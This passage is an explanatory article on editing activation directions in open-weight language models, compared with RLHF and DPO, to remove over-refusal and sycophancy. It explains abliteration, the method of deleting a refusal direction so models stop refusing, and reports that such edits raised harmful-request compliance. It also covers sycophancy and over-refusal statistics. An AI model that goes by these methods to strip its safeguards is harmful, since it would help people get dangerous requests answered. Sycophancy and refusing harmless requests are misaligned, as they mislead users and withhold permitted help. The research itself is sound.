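# Removing behaviours from open-weight language models by editing activation directions, compared with preference training

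## Open weights, activations and preference training

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The weights, or trained parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Developers release many of these models as chat assistants after training them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but this training does not always produce the behaviour that the person running the model wants. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat, an assistant that Meta released in 2023, refused to tell a user how to "kill the lights" in a room, replying that it should not encourage violent activities. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports this exchange and shows that the model complied with only 14.8% of a test set of harmless requests that look alarming.

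Two such faults are over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests, and sycophancy, in which it agrees with a user's mistaken view or drops a right answer because the user objected. Someone who has the weights can train the model further, typically on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Or they can find a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers along which the behaviour varies, and delete it with a little linear algebra and no further training. Deletion takes much less computation. It is harder to say whether it is also more precise, and even stating that question requires some technical concepts.

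### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which may be one token or may split into "learn" and "-ing". From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Llama 3) as the next one. It picks one, appends it, and goes again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens,

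$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}),$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the part of the response already written. The letter π is short for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means the model viewed as a source of probabilities.

Between the prompt and the probabilities sits a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network (the MLP) processes each token's vector separately. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector $x_i^{(l)}$ for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$ changes like this:

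$$\tilde x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big),\qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde x_i^{(l)}\big).$$

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, equal to the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation.

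Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream until a later layer subtracts it, so a signal from an early layer can reach all the layers above. Elhage and colleagues' framework also implies that the individual coordinates of the stream's vector are not special. If the whole space were rotated, and the matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So if anything in the stream has a meaning, it is more likely to be a direction than a single coordinate. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, so signals have to share dimensions.

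### Concepts as directions

A direction is a unit vector $\hat r$ in the space of activations, and the dot product $\hat r^{\top}x$ measures how much of it is present in an activation $x$. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store concepts as directions. It goes back to word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" was roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B are clear counterexamples to the strong form because they represent the days of the week on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rates the strong form as almost certainly false for models of this kind, but accepts that directions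 approximate some recognisable features over a useful range.

The weak form is harder to refute but also harder to rely on, because evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models. The result can also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers fitted a linear probe, a classifier that looks for a direction, to distinguish black pieces from white ones in the model's activations, and got 62 to 75% accuracy. When they fitted the probe to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99%.

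Researchers partly understand why training produces directions at all. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) showed in a simplified model that next-token prediction and gradient descent together push concepts towards linear form. They then confirmed some of the theory's predictions in Llama 2. These linear directions need not be perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of overlapping "cat" and "happy" directions that a suitable pair of probes can still tell apart perfectly. Although the overlap doesn't prevent the concepts from being read separately, deleting everything that lies along "cat" also removes part of "happy".

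Editing a behaviour needs only the weak form, and only for that behaviour in that model. Work on refusal made the technique widely known. In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction by subtracting one average activation from another. Deleting this direction stopped the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga and described yoga as potentially dangerous. Making the deletion permanent by editing the weights is commonly called abliteration.

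### Preference training: RLHF

A chat model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning first, where it learns to imitate example answers, and then preference training, where it learns from comparisons. Zeng and colleagues imagine a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology and a new deadline. The other suggests saying "you were busy", since professors have to deal with it. A person marks the polite response as better. The prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ (w for "win") and the dispreferred response $y_l$ (l for "lose") form one preference pair.

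Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, turns a pile of such pairs into a scoring function. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt, so that one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the signal is a noisy one. A separate network, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

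$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, people should be equally likely to pick either one. When one leads by 2, they should pick it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people actually made.

After that the language model itself goes back into training. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more probable, at a price for drifting from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

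$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy made before this training; $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal D$ and responses from the model; and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is penalised. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards responses unlike any the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores for such responses are unreliable.

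KL divergence is the measure of drift:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmless question with "Sorry" 90% of the time, and only 10% of the time after an edit. If all other openings are grouped together, the divergence is about 1.76. A shift from 50% to 60% would give about 0.02. Summing over every possible response is impractical, so, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, programmers sample responses from the model and average the difference in log-probability between the two models. The same quantity is used to measure how much direction editing changes a model, with the original model as the reference.

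### Preference training: DPO

Direct preference optimisation, DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ is out of reach for a real model. But solving for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$, and when two responses answer the same prompt, the $Z$ terms cancel in the difference between their rewards. Write $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which a response has become likelier since training began. Putting the difference in rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula then leaves a loss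 that involves only the language model and its frozen copy:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

The average now runs over the preference pairs in $\mathcal D$. $\rho(y_w)$ is the factor for the preferred response and $\rho(y_l)$ is the factor for the dispreferred one. $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from before, and $\beta$ again controls how close the model stays to its reference. At the start of training, both factors equal one, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with the most weight on the pairs the model currently gets most wrong.

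The DPO loss measures improvement over the reference model, so it can fall while the trained model is still more likely to give the wrong answer. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to flatter as to correct, and training reduces this to 10 times. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.10, but the model still flatters. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods pursue the same objective only when the reference model does not favour the dispreferred responses too strongly. This condition is most likely to fail when the behaviour to be removed is ingrained in the reference model.

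Preference training can also cause sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes one way this happens. If raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the reward model learns that bias, and optimising against the reward model makes agreement with false beliefs more common. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model, because training has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with a false premise. Not all sycophancy comes from preferences, however. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 open checkpoints from base model to release and found two distinct sycophantic behaviours. Every base model already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present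 in every checkpoint after further training.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training that strengthens refusal of toxic prompts also leads models to refuse harmless prompts with similar wording, a problem known as over-refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) report that teaching models to reason before they answer has only partly reduced the problem. They found that in current open models the reasoning often acts as a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made.

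### Three tests of precision

A precise edit passes three tests:

- The unwanted behaviour falls.
- The legitimate behaviour next to it survives. A model cured of over-refusal still declines what it should decline, and a model cured of sycophancy still gives way when the user is right.
- Everything else stays as it was. Any other change is an off-target effect.

Wang and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7B-Chat show how badly the first test can mislead on its own. Deleting a direction for false refusal raised compliance with harmless but alarming requests from 14.8% to 100%, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues then subtracted the part of the direction that it shared with proper refusal and deleted only the remainder. This raised harmless compliance less, to 65.6%, but kept harmful compliance at 3.1%, close to its original level. Accuracy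 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 47.6% to 47.2%.

Researchers measure these effects using rollouts, the responses that a model generates to a set of test prompts. One common set for refusal is XSTest. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses its 250 safe prompts to measure over-refusal and its 200 unsafe prompts to check whether the model still refuses when it should. A second model, called a judge, labels the responses. The judge in that study labels refusal and harm separately, because a response can avoid refusing without providing what the prompt asked for.

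Sycophancy needs more care because an edit that lowers the rate of changed answers may simply have made the model less likely to change its answers in general, even when the user is right. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes its answer only when pressure from the user outweighs its initial preference for that answer.

To check that the model's other behaviour hasn't changed, researchers use benchmarks such as MMLU together with KL divergence from the original model. Wang and colleagues discarded any candidate direction whose deletion produced a KL divergence above 0.2 in the first-token probabilities. Neither check is enough alone, because a small average divergence can hide a large change on a few prompts, and a benchmark covers only the questions in it.

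Preference training can also lower benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues found that their RLHF models scored lower than the original GPT-3 on several reading-comprehension benchmarks and on French-to-English translation, a drop they call an "alignment tax". They reversed most of it by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF updates.

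## Finding the direction of a behaviour from runs of the model

Most researchers find a direction by comparing the model's activations on two sets of inputs, one on which it shows the behaviour and one on which it does not. They run the model on both sets, record the activations at some layer and token, average them within each set, and subtract one average from the other. This does not change the weights, and a few hundred inputs are often enough.

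Let $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ be the activation at layer $l$ and token position $i$ when the model runs on text $t$. If $D^+$ is the set with the behaviour and $D^-$ the set without it, the difference in means is

$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{t\in D^+}x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{t\in D^-}x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

Dividing $r$ by its own length gives the unit vector $\hat r$, which is the direction.

A single activation reflects everything about a text, including its subject, length and wording. Averaging the activations over many texts in each of two sets, then subtracting one average from the other, cancels the details that vary in the same way in both sets and keeps whatever separates them. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a simpler method, Activation Addition, which subtracts the activations of a single prompt from those of another, so any accidental difference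 between the two prompts stays in the vector.

Averaging can't remove an unrelated difference that is consistent between the two sets of prompts, though. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the first tracking refusal and the second chemistry. If activations average (3, 1) on the refused prompts and (1, 1) on the answered ones, the difference is (2, 0), which lies entirely along the refusal coordinate. If the refused prompts are also mostly about chemistry, their average might be (3, 5). The difference is then (2, 4), or about (0.45, 0.89) at unit length, so the supposed refusal direction is mostly chemistry.

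A classifier can find a worse direction than the difference in means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why, using true and false statements. Suppose the statements also vary in a second feature that is unrelated to truth, but whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the two sets, so it tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the second feature. The difference in means does not tilt, because the second feature has the same average in both sets. The two methods classified statements about equally well, but the difference in means had more influence on what the model then wrote. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found something similar for refusal. Of the directions they tested, the one that best separated the two classes of prompt was the worst one to delete.

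### Layer and token position

A 32-layer model processing a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations, and the difference in means varies by layer and position. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues use the activations at the end of the prompt, where the last few tokens of the template around the user's message mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request.

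Reading activations a few tokens earlier can change what the direction means. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template. Alongside the usual refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, it includes harmless prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. The refused harmless prompts lay closer to the other harmless prompts at the last instruction token, but closer to the other refused prompts at the last template token. The instruction token therefore seems to track harmfulness, and the template token refusal. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular.

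That clustering could also mean that the model misjudges some prompts by the time it reaches the template. To check, the researchers took harmless requests, such as one for help with making a cake, and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Deleting the direction from the earlier token to fix over-refusal could therefore weaken the model's recognition of harm without making it refuse less.

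The position where researchers read activations depends on the behaviour. Sycophancy appears in the answer, so they read activations there, either at one token or averaged over the whole response. They choose the layer mostly by trial. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) shows sycophancy steering at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B. A research post from the same year, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, used layer 29 of a 32-layer Llama 2 model of the same size. Both vectors changed the model's answers, so a behaviour probably has no single correct layer.

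### How Arditi and colleagues chose one vector

Arditi and colleagues computed their averages from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept another 32 of each for validation. They calculated the difference between the two averages at every layer for every template token after the instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidate directions.

Generating and reading full responses for every candidate would take a long time, so the selection relies on the probabilities of the first response token. Wang and colleagues, who followed the same approach for over-refusal, write the refusal score as

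$$\text{refusal score}=\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal R}p_t-\log\sum_{t\notin\mathcal R}p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ and $\mathcal R$ is a small set of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "Sorry". If these tokens share 90% of the probability, the score is about 2.2. At 50% it is zero, and at 10% it is about −2.2.

Arditi and colleagues then used the validation prompts to measure how far the refusal score fell on harmful prompts when they deleted each candidate from the activations, whether adding the candidate made the model refuse harmless prompts, and how much deleting it shifted the model's probabilities on harmless prompts, in KL divergence. They discarded any candidate that failed to induce refusal or shifted those probabilities too far. They also excluded the layers nearest the output, where a direction may do little more than suppress particular opening words.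 They chose the remaining candidate whose deletion reduced refusal the most.

The addition test guards against a false positive. Deleting a vector might stop refusals by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why adding the same vector makes the model refuse a harmless request. The procedure is weaker at detecting refusals that come after the first token. If a model opens with "Sure" and declines two sentences later, the refusal score would count that response as a success.

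For over-refusal, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful set with 128 harmless requests that look alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They kept only requests with a refusal score above zero, because requests the model would have answered anyway contain no false refusal and would dilute the average.

### Prompts, written answers and rollouts

The contrast that needs the least compute uses prompts alone, as Arditi and colleagues did. The model processes each prompt without generating a response, so the resulting direction captures the state from which the response would start. This suits refusal, which is often determined within the first few tokens. But harmful and harmless prompts also differ in what they ask for, and prompts alone can't capture behaviour that develops only after the response has begun.

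Putting two different instructions before the same question removes the difference in subject between the prompts. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of France after telling the model in one prompt that it is honest and in the other that it is dishonest. At the last token, the two activations are about 95% the same. Yet the model then writes "Paris" in one case and "Berlin" in the other, so some of the remaining 5% must determine which answer follows. The contrast can't show whether a model that gives a false answer on instruction is in the same state as one that does so unprompted.

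To find a direction for sycophancy, researchers often write a flattering and a candid answer to the same prompt and feed both to the model. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* used 5,000 such pairs from a dataset published by Anthropic. In one, a doctoral student describes his work and hobbies, says that private companies have too much influence on language research, and asks whether the model agrees. The two texts are identical until the final letter, which selects "Agree" in one and "Disagree" in the other, so the subject matter cancels when one text's activations are subtracted from the other's. The model answered that fortune cookies come from China when the resulting vector was added, and that no one knows for sure when it was subtracted. The user had given no opinion about fortune cookies, so the direction seems to cover going along with popular belief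 as well as agreeing with the user.

Because the two texts differ only in their final letter, part of the vector could encode the difference between "A" and "B". *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids this by reordering the options so that both texts end in "A", which is the user's suggestion in one text and the correct answer in the other. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) takes a similar precaution for personality traits, using 200 pairs of sentences per trait that match in length, topic and syntax.

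A reader of the 2023 post suggested that the vector might control how much the model takes the early part of the conversation into account, since the users in these prompts introduce themselves first and ask their question last. The post's author thought this unlikely, because the vector pointed towards words such as "agree" and away from words such as "truth" and "honesty".

The remaining weakness of written pairs is that the model wrote neither answer. Its activations show how it represents a sycophantic answer it reads, and it may be in a different state when it produces one. The two states appear to overlap, though. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* took its vector from multiple-choice answers, but adding that vector led the model to praise a user's plan to eat only dessert, and subtracting it led the model to advise against the plan.

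### Persona vectors

The third source of contrast is the model's own rollouts. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy, built from responses the model writes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and extends it to models that have not had chat training. A researcher writes one instruction that calls for the trait and another that calls for its opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. A judge scores each response from 0 to 100 on the trait and, separately, on coherence. The researcher discards responses that score too low on either, averages the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, and takes the difference in means between the two groups. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions and five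 phrasings of the instruction, which gave 100 rollouts per trait.

A rollout captures the behaviour in the model's own words and over the whole answer. The filter matters because a model does not always follow the instruction, and a candid answer in the sycophantic group would bring the two averages closer together.

The filter's accuracy depends on the judge's. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) checked a judge by asking four people to label 100 responses, including some the judge had rejected. They saw a clear trait in 79 responses and no clear signal in the other 21. Because some responses are unclear even to people, there is a reason to use the judge only to sort responses into three broad groups, as that study did.

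The method also misses any form of the trait that the questions do not bring out. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted their sycophantic rollouts by type, few offered the user emotional validation, partly because of the questions used. A vector made from those rollouts may do little to stop a model from telling upset users what they want to hear. A vector's effect also depends on the form of the text. In a test on the trait "evil", a vector from descriptions of a character raised the trait score by 21.5 points in dialogue but by 6.7 in narration.

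Sometimes a model produces no rollouts to sort. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract vectors for 53 traits from two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy was among the traits that steering increased most. But when the instruction contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples, so there was nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b did work in the original, so a failed extraction does not prove that the direction is missing. Both models already showed all nine traits relevant to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, and adding the vectors for these traits barely changed their scores.

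*VSPO* (2026) combines rollouts with written pairs. The small model writes a response, and a stronger model rewrites it twice, once towards the property of interest and once away from it. The two versions share a subject and most of their content. The small model doesn't have to produce the unwanted behaviour, but the text is no longer entirely its own writing.

Even a careful contrast between responses can capture differences other than the behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses to the same prompts, but does not treat it as a direct measure of misalignment because it may also encode differences in content or style.

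### What else the direction carries

Contamination of this kind is why Wang and colleagues subtracted the overlap with proper refusal from their over-refusal direction before deleting it. If $w$ is the over-refusal vector and $\hat v$ the unit vector for proper refusal, the cleaned vector is

$$w'=w-\lambda\,(\hat v^{\top}w)\,\hat v.$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ removes the overlap, and smaller values leave some of it in. The choice of $\lambda$ affects responses to borderline requests, such as how to cut the head off a fish. A cautious model's output includes a warning that this "can be harmful to the fish's health", and lowering $\lambda$ makes the edited model more likely to just explain how to do it.

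With the overlap removed, the method worked to varying degrees on all five models that Wang and colleagues tested. Compliance with alarming but harmless requests rose from 4.7% to 30.5% in Llama-2-70B-Chat, but the edited model still refused most of them. In Llama 3 8B, it rose from 27.3% to 47.6%, but compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 3.1% to 6.1%.

The same subtraction can protect abilities. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, measured the overlap between a raw refusal direction and directions for logic, coding and features of style. In Qwen3-VL-2B, its cosine similarity was about −0.22 with logic and 0.18 with coding. A cosine of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of a vector's squared length. Cristofano used regression to estimate the part of the refusal direction that the other directions could predict, and removed that part before editing. In Qwen3-VL-4B,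 the raw and cleaned edits both reduced refusals on the test prompts to zero, but the KL divergence at the first token on ordinary encyclopaedia text was 2.088 after the raw edit and 0.044 after the cleaned one.

I would be wary of crediting the whole improvement to the cleaning.

Cristofano's method also adjusts the strength of the edit at each layer and repeats the extraction in several passes. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the known directions explained only about 3.5% of the variance in the refusal vector on the first pass.

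Another way to try to prevent contamination is to match the topics of the harmful and harmless prompts, so that subtraction cancels the topic and leaves only refusal. Petrov (2026) tested this on Qwen 3.5 2B in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*. He sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote harmless prompts on the same topics, for example matching hacking with defensive security. With the resulting directions, the model still refused at least nine of ten test prompts, however strong the edit. Directions from the same harmful prompts and 400 unmatched everyday instructions eliminated refusal on all ten.

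Petrov's explanation is that deleting the matched difference changed too little because it was about a tenth as long as the unmatched one. But directional ablation normally rescales the vector to unit length, which makes its original length irrelevant, and Petrov does not report whether he did this. Another possible explanation is that harmless prompts about hacking or drugs already activate some of the refusal signal, so matching would subtract part of it. One small model and ten test prompts are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the result does show that a more carefully controlled contrast may fail to give a working direction.

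### The average of ordinary text

Some contamination is unrelated to the subject of the prompts. Activations cluster far from zero, so they all point in roughly the same direction. Subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels this shared component only if both sets contain the same amount of it. Otherwise the difference points partly along the average activation of ordinary text, and deleting that direction changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

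Dang and Ngo worked out the consequences at the last layer, where only a rescaling step and the output matrix remain between the activation and the next token's probabilities. There, the effect of deleting a unit direction $u$ from an activation $h$ depends on the cosine between them,

$$\kappa(h)=\frac{h^{\top}u}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The edit does not change an activation whose cosine with the direction is zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the standard refusal direction had an average cosine of −0.28 with activations on ordinary prompts and 0.32 with those on harmful ones. The edit was therefore almost as strong on ordinary prompts as on the harmful ones it was meant for, and strengthening it would increase both effects.

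Their remedy, Centered Ablation, subtracts the common part from the direction. If $\hat\mu$ is the unit vector along the average of ordinary activations, the new direction is

$$u_{\mathrm{CA}}=\frac{u-(u^{\top}\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu}{\lVert u-(u^{\top}\hat\mu)\,\hat\mu\rVert}.$$

The new direction keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-\omega^2}$ of the distance between the two averages, where $\omega=|u^{\top}\hat\mu|$ is the size of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, $\omega$ is 0.44, so about 90% of the distance remains. The average cosine with ordinary prompts fell to zero, and the cosine with harmful prompts rose to 0.58.

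Dang and Ngo counted an ordinary answer as rewritten if its text was less than half similar to the original. In Llama-3.2-3B, the standard edit rewrote 44% of ordinary answers and the centred edit rewrote 26%. The centred edit also removed refusal more effectively, with 19% of responses to harmful requests still opening with a refusal, compared with 86% after the standard edit. In Gemma-2-9B, the standard edit made the model repeat itself uselessly on half of the prompts, and centring reduced this to 1%.

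Centring helped more when the overlap $\omega$ was larger. In the four models with $\omega$ above 0.3, it reduced the share of ordinary answers that were rewritten by 12 to 40 percentage points. In the four with $\omega$ below 0.13, it changed that share by at most 5 points. Since $\omega$ is computed from activations alone, a researcher can estimate the likely benefit before generating any text with the edited model.

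The standard edit changed 88% of ordinary answers in Gemma-2-2B, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, moved by at most 0.7 points in every model. A model can still pick the right option out of four after an edit that alters most of its prose, so a multiple-choice exam would have revealed almost none of these changes. A judge that compared the answers in pairs found most of the changed ones no worse than the originals, but a precise edit would not have changed them.

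An alternative keeps the direction unchanged and removes only the amount by which an activation exceeds the average for ordinary text along it. This protects ordinary text on average, but it still changes individual texts that contain more or less of the common part than average. In the three models with the largest overlap, the share of ordinary answers it changed was 39 to 46 percentage points higher than with Centered Ablation. It removed refusal somewhat more effectively in a few models.

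After centring, Gemma-2-9B no longer began its responses with refusals, but 116 of 240 responses still went on to deflect the request. Dang and Ngo also tried to remove emotional tone, such as happiness or sadness. At three times the normal strength, the edit removed 60% of the emotional words but lowered the judge's rating of the emotion by only 19 points, and it rewrote more than half of the unrelated answers.

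These results apply to edits at the last layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues deleted their direction at every layer. Other developers project out the average activation for harmless prompts at earlier layers too. Young (2026) notes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the evidence for that version comes mainly from blog posts.

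## Removing the direction from activations or weights

Once researchers have a direction, they can remove it in three basic ways: subtract a multiple of the vector from the activations, delete the activations' component along it, or change the weights so that no layer's output has a component along it. A made-up example with three coordinates shows how these methods differ and what each one damages.

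Suppose the behaviour is sycophancy, and the average activation is (3, 1, 2) when the model flatters the user and (1, 1, 1) when it doesn't. The difference in means is $r=(2,0,1)$. Its length is $\sqrt5$, so the direction $\hat r$ is about (0.89, 0, 0.45). The amount of $r$ in an activation $x$ is

$$c(x)=\frac{r^{\top}x}{r^{\top}r}.$$

This comes to 1.6 for the flattering average and 0.6 for the ordinary average. An individual flattering response might have the activation (4, 2, 1), for which the value is 1.8.

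### Adding a multiple of the vector

Activation steering adds the same vector to every activation at a chosen layer:

$$x'=x+\alpha r.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. With $\alpha=-1$, the flattering average (3, 1, 2) moves to the ordinary average (1, 1, 1). The edit subtracts the same amount whether or not the model was about to flatter, so an activation already at (1, 1, 1) moves to (−1, 1, 0), where the amount of $r$ is −0.4.

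Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals in their 13 chat models about as well as deleting the direction did. They then measured the probability each edited model assigned to answers that the original model had written to everyday instructions. For Llama 3 8B, their loss figures correspond to a typical probability of 82% per token before any edit, 81% after deletion and 64% after subtraction. In every model, the probability was lower after subtraction than after deletion.

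Adding a vector to strengthen a behaviour can also affect a model's other abilities. Wang and colleagues added the proper-refusal vector alongside their over-refusal edit to keep Llama-2-7B-Chat cautious about harmful requests. The model refused more, but it did worse on MMLU and on a science exam. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 45.3 to 64.6 at one of the stronger settings. This happened because the edited model declined to answer more often, which raises the score on that test, so a higher benchmark score can also be an off-target effect.

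### Deleting the component

Directional ablation removes however much of the direction each activation contains:

$$x'=x-\hat r\hat r^{\top}x.$$

Multiplying the dot product $\hat r^{\top}x$ by $\hat r$ gives the vector to subtract. The flattering activation (4, 2, 1) contains 1.8 of $r$, so ablation gives

$$(4,2,1)-1.8\,(2,0,1)=(0.4,\,2,\,-0.8).$$

Subtracting the component of an activation along $r$ leaves the activation perpendicular to $r$. Arditi and colleagues do this for every token, after each attention and MLP step in every layer, because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back.

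Ablation adjusts to each activation, but it also removes the 0.6 of $r$ that ordinary activations contain. The ordinary average (1, 1, 1) becomes (−0.2, 1, 0.4), and so does the flattering average, since the two differ only along $r$. This makes the averages identical, as intended, but moves both to a new point. Later layers then receive ordinary activations unlike those they received in training.

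Centered Ablation, the remedy from Dang and Ngo, avoids this. In the example, $r$ and the ordinary average $m=(1,1,1)$ have a dot product of 3, and so does $m$ with itself, so the projection subtracts $m$ exactly once:

$$q=(2,0,1)-(1,1,1)=(1,-1,0).$$

The new vector still separates the two averages, since its dot product is 2 with the flattering average and 0 with the ordinary one. Ablating it leaves the ordinary average at (1, 1, 1) and changes the flattering average to (2, 2, 2), which points the same way but is twice as long. Most current models rescale an activation to a standard length before a layer processes it, so the next layer would receive the same input in both cases.

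The repair reduces the distance between the averages along the direction from 2.24 to 1.41. The activation (4, 2, 1) becomes (3, 3, 1), which still contains 1.4 of the original $r$. Whether that remainder keeps the model flattering depends on which of the two directions the later layers use, and the averages alone don't show which one that is.

### Writing the deletion into the weights

Only some of a transformer's matrices write to the residual stream. They are the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP steps in every layer. Some models also have a matrix that encodes token positions. Weight orthogonalisation changes each of these matrices $W$ to

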